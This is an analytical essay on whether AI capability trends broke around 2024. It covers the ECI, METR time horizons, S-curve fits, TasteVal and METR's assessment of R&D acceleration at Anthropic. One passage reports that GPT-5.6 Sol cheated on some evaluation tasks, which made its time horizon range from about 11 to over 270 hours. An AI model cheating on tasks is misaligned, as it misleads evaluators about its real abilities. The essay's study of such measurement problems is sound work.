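Carrying the best score forward to every day turns a halt into a visible flat line. But a test that treats a year of repeated values as 365 independent observations will find false breaks in ordinary gaps between releases. Another option is to test the length of the gap between records. If records have been arriving at random, once every two months on average, a gap of six months or more has a probability of about 5%. This uses the absence of new records as evidence, but a long gap can also mean that companies have delayed their releases.

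### What happens after a break

At best, a break test gives a range of dates for a change. It can't identify the cause, and several things may have happened within that range. Epoch AI notes that models began producing written reasoning, developers expanded reinforcement learning, and models used more computation per answer within the same few months. A test on the dates alone can't separate the effects of these changes. Comparing models that have only one of these features would help, as would plotting the scores against a different variable, such as compute.

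The test also can't show whether the new slope will last. Suppose a benchmark score has been rising by 2 points a quarter, and a new training method adds a total of 6 points over three quarters. The score then rises by 4 points a quarter during that time, and a break test with enough data would correctly detect that the slope had doubled. But if the method added nothing more after that, someone who extended the new slope for another two years would overshoot by 16 points.

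The new slope is also poorly measured at first. With the same noise and regular spacing, a slope fitted to four points has a standard error more than five times that of a slope fitted to twelve. Including some data from before the break makes the estimate steadier but pulls it towards the old slope. Hansen says there is no good theory of how to forecast after a break. He recommends combining economic judgment with only the data after the break, since more complicated rules seem to gain little. That advice assumes the break is real. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, longer histories usually gave better forecasts, which is a reason to be fairly sure of the break before discarding the older data.

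## Did AI progress stall or change regime in 2024?

In late 2024, AI progress seemed to be both slowing down and speeding up. OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, in September and the full version of o1 in December. In November, press reports said that larger pretraining runs at leading companies had produced disappointing results. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training, and it scored below o1. GPT-5, released that August, scored much higher than GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI estimated that it had probably used less training compute.

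The next table shows these models' scores on two versions of the same scale. The ECI scores are from Epoch AI's data as of September 2026. The capability estimates are from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where one unit equals roughly 24 ECI points.

| Model | Release | Reasoning model | ECI | Capability estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | no | 126.2 | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | no | 128.8 | 1.77 |
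| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | no | 130.0 | 1.81 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | yes | 135.8 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | yes | 142.7 | 2.28 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | no | 137.6 | 2.09 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | yes | 150.0 | 2.65 |

### What did scale add, and what did reasoning add?

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o by 0.32 units in nine and a half months, and the best-known difference between the two is GPT-4.5's larger size. o1 improved on GPT-4o by 0.51 units in seven months, and the main difference between those two was the new method.

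Converting these gains into equivalent increases in compute requires an estimate of how much capability rises with compute when nothing else changes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates this from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe. On average, ten times the compute raised capability by 0.39 units. At that rate, GPT-4.5's gain is equivalent to using about 7 times the compute, and o1's to about 21 times. The rate varies a lot between Llama families, so the ranges are wide, from 5 to 14 times for GPT-4.5 and from 13 to 70 times for o1.

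GPT-4.5's gain probably didn't all come from scale, because developers also improve their algorithms and data. The same paper's central estimate is that these improvements add about 0.3 units a year at fixed compute, or 0.24 units between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. That leaves 0.08 units for scale, which is less than the gain expected from doubling compute. OpenAI hasn't published the compute of either model, but if GPT-4.5 used many times as much as GPT-4o, this gain would be small for the increase. However, the estimate could be as low as 0.1 units a year, in which case scale added 0.24 units, the gain expected from about four times the compute. We can't tell from the public numbers whether GPT-4.5 improved less than its size should have predicted.

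GPT-4.5 was disappointing mainly by the standard that o1 had just set, and it did not fall below the older trend. Before April 2024, the best models gained 0.352 units a year. Extending that rate from GPT-4o gives 2.05 for February 2025, and GPT-4.5 reached 2.09. The faster rate that followed would have given 2.32. Epoch AI's data give a similar result. When GPT-4.5 came out, the trend for non-reasoning models stood at 135.6, 2 points below its actual score, while the trend for reasoning models stood at 143.8. GPT-4.5 is one of the ten models used to fit the non-reasoning trend, so it raised that line a little, but its shortfall of about 6 points against the reasoning trend is much too large for this to matter.

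GPT-5 is a clearer case. It beat GPT-4.5 by 0.56 units in about five months. With an unchanged recipe, a gain of that size would take about 28 times as much compute at the average Llama rate. If GPT-5 used less than that, the old relation between training compute and capability no longer held for OpenAI's models. That would be a regime change in how capability scales with training compute, regardless of the trend over time.

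### Did the loss depart from its law?

No public evidence shows that the pretraining loss of a frontier model has departed from its scaling law. To detect a departure, an outsider would need the compute of several successive models, their losses on the same text, and some assurance that the developer used the same recipe for all of them. In the best public test, Marin's Delphi suite, the result was within 0.2% of the forecast, but at a scale far below GPT-4.5.

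OpenAI has since published some of the missing data, including the log-perplexity of its base models, which is another name for their pretraining loss. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as GPT-5.5.

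A flat loss would contradict the scaling law only if OpenAI had kept increasing the scale of pretraining. It may instead have kept pretraining at a similar scale and put the extra effort into reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was the one larger model, and its loss was evidently lower, as the law predicts. We can't tell whether its loss fell as far as predicted without knowing its training compute.

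The flat stretch may also be partly a measurement artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published figures don't correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same text into 10% fewer tokens, an equally good model would have about 11% higher loss per token, which could hide a real improvement. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Thezvi doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text to measure on.

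If the figures are roughly right, reasoning models changed the relationship between loss and benchmark scores. GPT-5.2 had a higher loss than GPT-4.5 but an ECI of 153.3, almost 16 points above GPT-4.5's. A two-stage forecast predicts loss from compute, then benchmark score from loss. One fitted to older models would have ranked these two in the wrong order, even with both losses known exactly, because its second stage no longer applied. The first stage may have held throughout.

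### How large was the change?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted a line with one break to the record-setting models and found the break in April 2024 (a figure caption in the same paper gives March). The slope was 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after, or 1.95 times as steep. On its own, this is fairly weak evidence of an acceleration, because the ratio is below the paper's threshold of 2 for reporting one and the method often gave false alarms in simulations.

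Epoch AI later reported that growth in the best ECI score also accelerated in April 2024, by 90%. This finding adds little independent confirmation because it uses much the same benchmark results and a similar scale. The same analysis found a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in METR's time horizons, which are based on different tasks.

Epoch AI later sorted models by type instead of by date, using data to the end of August 2026. The scores of record-setting reasoning models have risen 14 points a year since September 2024, while those of record-setting non-reasoning models rose 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The reasoning line also started 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line in September 2024, a lead equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate. Extending the non-reasoning line to June 2026 gives a predicted score of 144, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5,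 released that month, scored 162.5.

The lead at the start matters for forecasting because a one-off jump raises every later score by the same amount, while a steeper slope adds more each year. Fable 5 scored 18.8 points above the old line. The jump accounts for about 5 of those points, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest.

### Eight curves on four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared the eight curves in the next table by scoring them on later data. In the table, t is time in years and the other letters are fitted coefficients.

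| Curve | Formula | Path of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One rate for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Broken line | One line, or two with a break if BIC favours it | Sudden change of rate |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
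| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Constant percentage growth above a base |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at date t₀ |

Epoch AI fitted these curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index it built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, a model has five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and can't use external tools.

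On the first three, progress was clearly faster than a single straight line predicts. The reasoning split fit these best, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and a slope two to three times as steep. On WeirdML, the straight line fit best. These conclusions held in all four versions of the data that Epoch AI tried.

The reasoning split had an advantage, however, because it uses each model's type, whereas the other curves use only the date. Most of the test also came after the change. The first forecasts start from September 2024 for the mathematics index and from January 2025 for WeirdML, so on those two measures the test shows only which curve best describes progress once reasoning models exist.

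WeirdML is also weaker evidence against an acceleration than it might seem, because the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. A test with such a short baseline could easily have missed a doubling in the rate.

On each of the three accelerating measures, several curves that bend smoothly upwards predicted about as well as the split, so Epoch AI concludes that it can't determine a precise growth rate. The choice of curve makes a large difference to long-range forecasts. A quadratic through the ECI scores of GPT-4, o1-mini and Claude Fable 5 misses GPT-5's score by only 2 points. By June 2026 it is rising by 19 points a year, compared with 14 for the reasoning line. For June 2028, the quadratic predicts 211 and the line predicts 190, a difference as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

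### Why does the bend come before o1-preview?

If reasoning models caused the acceleration, the break should come in September 2024 or later. The two broken-line fits put it in April, which seems to be a serious objection to that explanation, although part of the discrepancy could come from the method.

A line made of two joined segments cannot represent a jump. If scores jump and then rise faster than before, the fitted line has to steepen before the jump to meet the later points. Epoch AI's two lines show how large this effect can be. The reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model existed. A fit that joined the two lines exactly would put the bend in February even if nothing had changed until September.

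The scores themselves give the objection more support. According to Epoch AI's data, the best non-reasoning score barely rose in almost a year, from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Over the following year it rose 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. Part of that rise came before o1-preview. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 130 in June 2024, less than four months after Claude 3 Opus and 3.5 points above it.

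One explanation is that GPT-4 was unusually far ahead when it came out, and other developers needed the flat year to catch up. GPT-4's score is also very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130. Another explanation is that something improved before reasoning models arrived. Developers may already have been using more reinforcement learning after pretraining, a change that Epoch AI says its split can't separate from others. Both explanations could be true. There is good evidence that progress sped up during 2024, and reasoning models are the most plausible main cause, but the data don't show that they caused all of the acceleration.

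### Has everything accelerated?

The three accelerating measures consist largely of mathematics and programming. Developers have worked hard on both, and both suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI therefore warns that the acceleration may be less general than it appears from the headline figures. It offers the same explanation for WeirdML, whose tight limits on attempts and tools differ from the conditions that recent training has focused on.

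Later results show that gains can be uneven even within these fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has an ECI of 166 overall, but 170 on mathematics alone and 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall and 167 on software engineering. These differences amount to several months of progress, so a developer that shifts its effort between two skills could change the slope of either skill's curve without changing the average.

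This objection mainly narrows the claim to tasks with automatically checkable answers, where progress sped up in 2024. These measures provide little evidence about whether progress also sped up in writing, advice or management, where good work is harder to verify.

### Has the faster pace lasted?

*METR Time Horizons*, a post about a related measure, argues with good reason that the faster pace will probably end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. A tenfold increase in spending on reinforcement learning adds only 9% to the cost of a training run if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the budget, but makes the run 5.5 times as expensive if it starts at half.

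The ECI had shown no such slowdown by November 2026, although no release set a new record between Claude Fable 5 in June and the end of August. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in early September, within a point of the 165.3 that the reasoning trend predicted. In *The Epoch Brief* in November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above what the trend before Astra had predicted. Epoch AI had projected about 168 for early November, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174.

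A result at the upper edge of a 90% interval isn't strong evidence of another break, since about one new record in twenty should land above that edge by chance. Scores from different editions of the index also aren't exactly comparable, because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as new results arrive and has changed its method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the change. If the next two or three records are also about 6 points above the line, that will be hard to attribute to chance or revisions.

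### A later break in research taste

One new benchmark does show a break after 2024. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures experimental research taste, meaning how well a model chooses experiments and interprets their results. It has eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting pretraining data. The model being tested, the Researcher, describes each experiment in words. A second model, the Coder, implements the experiment and reports the results. The Coder is the same in every run. Each run can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip.

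Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and the best attempt at each is the baseline. The main measure is the compute multiplier. If a model needs 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40 hours, its multiplier is 2.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, six times on each problem. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Across frontier models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months (95% interval 6.6 to 54) until 11 December 2025, when GPT-5.2 was released, and every 3 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5) after that. In a test that searched for the break date, the probability of finding such a break by chance was below 0.1%.

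If we ignore how much compute the models needed, however, their final scores relative to the expert's doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant break (p = 0.12).

The difference may come partly from the way scores rise during a run. Suppose an expert reaches 30% of the final score after one hour, 60% after 4 hours and 100% after 40. A model that finishes at 30% has a multiplier of 1/40, and one that finishes at 60% has a multiplier of 4/40, so doubling the final score raises the multiplier fourfold. Going from 60% to 100% is a smaller proportional gain, but it raises the multiplier tenfold because the expert needed another 36 hours to make it. Steady progress in final scores could therefore produce an accelerating multiplier as models approach the expert's level. It's hard to tell how much of the break this effect explains, because Jaffe and Sherburn compare older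 models with GPT-4 and many newer ones with Claude Opus 5.0 before converting the results to human units.

The ECI gives another reason for caution. GPT-5.2 Pro, released on the same day as GPT-5.2, scored 155.1 when the reasoning trend was at 155.0, so general capability did not speed up at that point. But the TasteVal multiplier began to rise faster relative to ECI, doubling with every 15.7 points before the break and every 4.6 points afterwards.

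Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the clear scoring made their problems too easy. On four of them, they hid the scoring method from Claude Opus 5.0 and the older Claude Opus 4.5. The multipliers fell by roughly half, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. The newer model's relative lead stayed about the same, so at least in this small test, the rapid improvement didn't depend on having a clear score to aim at. The problems are much smaller than frontier research, and none requires the model to decide which question is worth studying.

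Forecasts depend heavily on which measure the forecaster extends. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the 3-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, a published model of how AI might speed up its own development, its median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. The post-break trend covers less than a year, and the final scores would not support such a change.

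### What METR found at Anthropic

All these studies look at models from the outside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is based on the developer's internal data. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed employees and studied data on training compute, AI use and unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of that baseline period falls after the 2024 break, so this would be a further acceleration. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth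 in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

The uncertainty is wider than that interval. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3. METR also warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress during the baseline period may have been unusually slow. The news blog Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4.

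Anthropic was catching up with the industry, which probably explains part of the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. In the public ECI data, Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5. Sonnet 4.5 was 5 points below the industry's reasoning trend, and Fable 5 was on it, so Anthropic's rate of improvement could rise by a factor of 1.7 while the industry's best score stayed on the same trend. Bot Mutiny reports two other explanations from METR, that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

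The change may also have been a single step. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its pace. Including the unreleased models makes that much harder to argue and raises the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. A single step and a faster pace lead to different forecasts. If the index normally rises by 13 points a year, a one-off step of 6 points would bring the two-year gain to 32 points, while a doubled pace would bring it to 52.

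METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers. If the pace has doubled, this implies that it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because faster individual work doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

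Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the conclusions but said that revealing what drives the speedup could help others go faster. In its companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

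METR's finding still leads to a prediction the public can test. If Anthropic keeps up its doubled pace, its released models should soon rise well above the industry's 14-point line. Claude Fable 5.2, 6 points above the line, is the first to do so.

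## Do METR's time horizons show exponential growth or an S-curve?

METR based its conclusion about Anthropic mainly on a capability index, whose points have no everyday meaning. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is measured in hours of human work and has no upper limit. Researchers have fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the same set of time horizons, and the two curves give very different forecasts.

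### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes:

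$$p(t)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log_2\frac{h}{t}\right)$$

Here t is the length of the task, p is the probability of success, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two figures imply a β of about 0.57, so GPT-5 should complete about 36% of tasks that are twice as long as its 50% horizon.

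A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies widely from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts at the same task therefore add much less information than attempts at new tasks would.

Finally, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and calculates the doubling time from its slope.

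### What METR claimed

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR projected that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. The paper estimates o3's horizon at about 110 minutes. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take 6.5 more doublings, or just under four years at seven months each.

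The paper also said the trend may have sped up since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the faster pace at perhaps one doubling every four months.

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228. On the new version, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, every 131 days since 2023, and about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models with earlier scores. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools, so the long trend still depends on older measurements.

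In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent time horizons by up to about a fifth. The correction hardly affects the trend, because a fifth is about a third of one doubling, and the longest measured horizon had doubled about six times between the start of 2024 and late 2025, from about 4 minutes to about 5 hours.

### The case for an S-curve

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani used METR's original horizons for 15 frontier models, the latest from November 2025. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons themselves, not to their logarithms, and found the inflection at 6 June 2025. On this curve, growth had been slowing for months by the time the paper appeared in February 2026.

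They also built a model with two components. The base component represents pretraining and ordinary post-training, and the reasoning component multiplies it in models trained to reason:

$$h=\gamma_1\,b(d)\,\big(1+\gamma_2\,r(d)\big)$$

Here d is the release date, b and r are the base and reasoning components, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their sizes. For models without reasoning, r is zero. When both components follow S-curves, the fitted inflection points fall on 21 November 2024 for the base component and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning component. The researchers also tried exponentials and flexible splines for the components.

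| Fit | Mean squared error (minutes²) | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 |
| Two components, S-curves | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two components, splines | 512 | 23 |
| Two components, exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

To explain why S-curves could look exponential, Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about a product of k S-curves whose inflections are evenly spaced at intervals of α:

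$$f(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\sigma(x-i\alpha),\qquad \frac{d\ln f}{dx}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big[1-\sigma(x-i\alpha)\big]$$

x is time. The formula on the right, which follows directly from the definition of f, gives the percentage growth rate. Each component contributes almost 1 to this rate until it nears its inflection and almost nothing once it is well past it. With three components, the rate therefore falls from 3 to 2, then to 1, then to zero. Growth is exponential at first and remains fast until the last inflection, after which the product levels off.

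The theorem doesn't explain the whole record, though, because METR's horizons grew faster from 2024, and growth from a fixed set of components can only slow down. The fitted model accounts for the speedup by switching on the reasoning component partway through. But if developers can add one new component, they might add others, and a steady supply would keep growth exponential. The researchers accept this and say that forecasting further growth depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is likely, which the curve can't show.

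### Minutes or logarithms?

The gap between 27 and 340 mostly reflects the different errors the two fits minimise, so it isn't decisive. The single S-curve minimises squared error in minutes, while METR's line minimises squared error in the logarithm of minutes.

GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes. A curve that put it at zero would add only 16 to the total squared error in minutes, while a curve that missed GPT-5's horizon by 10% would add almost 190. On a logarithmic scale, the error for GPT-4 would be infinite and the error for GPT-5 would be small. The S-curve's fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, whose horizons are also the most uncertain in minutes.

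The last row of the table shows that this comparison can mislead. With γ₂ close to zero, the two-component exponential becomes an ordinary exponential, so it could have matched METR's error of 340. Its error is more than eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted it to successes on individual tasks instead of to minutes. They acknowledge that errors from fits with different objectives aren't fairly comparable, and that they measured every error on the data used for fitting.

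METR responds to the general argument for an S-curve on its own page, without naming this paper. It calls a logistic curve a poor fit because growth had shown no sign of slowing and early data don't determine the ceiling. That only partly answers this paper, which places the S-curve's inflection point in the past, a claim that the time horizons of later models can test better.

### Where the ceiling would be

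The paper doesn't give the S-curve's ceiling, but we can estimate it because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection. On METR's original suite, o3 had a horizon of 92 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had a horizon of 110 minutes that July (METR's revised paper gives about 110 minutes for o3). The curve was therefore probably near 100 minutes at the inflection in early June, which implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes.

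The ceiling can't be much higher. With a mean squared error of 27 over 15 models, the squared errors total about 411, so the curve can't miss any single model by more than about 20 minutes. The curve must therefore have been below 130 minutes when Grok 4 came out, and its ceiling must be below 4 hours 20 minutes.

A model had already passed that level before the paper appeared. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest measured horizon in mid-January was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. METR had added that model to its page on 19 December 2025, when it still used the original task suite, so a change of tasks can't explain the result. One model's estimate is uncertain, but the next models had much longer measured horizons. Cotra gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR put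 Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

METR measured these two on the new suite, so the ceiling has to be converted to that suite's scale. GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 minutes on the old suite to 214 minutes on the new one. Costa's *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, which compared seven AI systems on both suites, also found that the differences between their horizons, on a logarithmic scale, were about 1.2 times as large on the new suite. With both adjustments, the ceiling is about 5.6 hours, and the most the S-curve allows is 7.7 hours.

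The next table compares this ceiling with exponentials that start from GPT-5's 214 minutes in August 2025.

| Forecast | February 2026 (hours) | March 2026 (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve at its ceiling | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| Doubling every 4 months | 10.1 | 12.0 |
| Doubling every 89 days | 14.8 | 18.7 |
| METR's estimate | about 12 (Opus 4.6) | at least 16 (Mythos Preview) |

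METR's March correction is much too small to make the S-curve fit. It may have lowered GPT-5's figure by up to a fifth, which would lower the exponential forecasts by the same share and bring the 89-day row closer to the measurements. The single S-curve and METR's original seven-month exponential have both failed. These results show only that the horizons hadn't levelled off where this S-curve predicted. They don't rule out a ceiling, because anyone could refit the curve with a higher one and a later inflection.

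### Does the two-component model do better?

The two-component model puts the slowdown later, so it is less clearly wrong. Ge and colleagues report that its projection stays close to METR's seven-month exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. Its projections should therefore have roughly matched the seven-month row above, which is about half of what METR measured for Opus 4.6 and less than half for Mythos Preview. It underestimated progress in early 2026, but no more than METR's original trend did.

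Its main prediction is the plateau after mid-2026. The reasoning component reaches its inflection point in June 2026 and can at most double after that. On the new suite, the seven-month line reaches about 9.6 hours by then, so the plateau would be at about 19 hours, or higher if the base component still had room to grow. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so the horizon data can't test this prediction.

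### Equal multiples, unequal steps

Both sides of this debate assume that a tenfold increase in the horizon means the same thing anywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated how a task's difficulty for an AI depends on human time using a flexible curve that could only stay level or rise, rather than assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

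The flexible curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A task that takes a person half an hour is therefore only slightly harder for a model than one that takes two minutes. This makes going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The curve also predicted success on held-out groups of tasks better than the straight line on all 12 measures, although some of the differences were small. Most of the improvement in prediction came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

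A flat stretch like this can make progress appear to accelerate. Suppose a model's ability grows by one unit a year, and doubling the task length takes one unit of ability outside the flat stretch but only a fifth of a unit inside it. The horizon then doubles once a year until it reaches 2 minutes, goes from 2 to 30 minutes in about nine months, and returns to doubling once a year. A forecaster who looked at the graph just after those nine months would see progress speed up fivefold, even though ability had grown at a constant rate.

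This is a serious concern for 2024 because frontier models crossed most of the flat region between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and April 2025, when o3 had one of about an hour and a half.

But METR's published acceleration probably doesn't come from this effect. METR's method assumes a straight line, so it never stretches the horizons of models in the flat region as the example does. Nguyen and Fithian found that, after rescaling, METR's horizons match the models' estimated abilities almost exactly (R² of 0.996), and better than the horizons from the flexible curve do. METR's graph is therefore closer to a graph of ability with its axis labeled in hours, and the ability estimates also bend in 2024. The faster pace also continued after models had left the flat region, whereas the pace in the example slows again.

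Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's graph. Their result mainly affects how to interpret the graph's hours. It also means that if METR adds tasks lasting several days, the relation between time and difficulty could be flat or steep in that range, so the horizon's growth could speed up or slow down even if ability kept growing at the same rate.

### Errors in the human times

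The human times are also uncertain, but METR's method treats them as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts, tasks with few attempts, and tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but counting failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

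This is what one would expect from errors that affect all tasks alike. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the slope stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled testers. If ordinary testers would have needed 32 hours for a task listed at 16, while the times for one-hour tasks are correct, then going from one hour to the longer task would take five doublings instead of four, and the true doubling time would be a fifth shorter than the published one. This is hard to check from the published data, particularly since only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the new suite have measured human completion times.

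### Why the current slope can't be read

The shortage of long tasks makes the newest horizons very imprecise. Suppose two models have horizons of 16 and 32 hours. With GPT-5's value of β, they would complete about 64% and 76% of eight-hour tasks. If the suite had 20 such tasks and repeated attempts at the same task mostly had the same result, each score would have a standard error of about 10 points, so the test couldn't reliably tell the models apart. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, its horizon is longer than most of the tasks, and METR has to extrapolate it from the fitted curve.

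The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon includes both 5.3 hours and 66 hours, which is wide enough to allow either a marked slowdown or a dramatic acceleration. GPT-5, released six months earlier, had a horizon of 3.6 hours. If Opus 4.6's horizon was 5.3 hours, the horizon was doubling every ten and a half months over that period. If it was 66 hours, the horizon was doubling about every six weeks. Uncertainty in GPT-5's own score widens this range further.

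How cheating is scored matters even more for later models. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust. The difference is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Depending on which figure they chose, a forecaster would see either a plateau after Mythos Preview or the fastest progress on record.

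ECI scores give an indirect estimate of the recent slope. Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that among the models METR measured, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five ECI points. The ECI trend for reasoning models is 14 points a year, which would mean a doubling about every 4.3 months. But this assumes that the relation holds beyond the models used to find it, and Naam thinks such projections badly overstate what models can do in real work.

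### Newer tasks and real work

METR has since added harder tasks. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented evidence on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Continued exponential growth counts against a plateau in mid-2026, at least for tasks with checkable answers.

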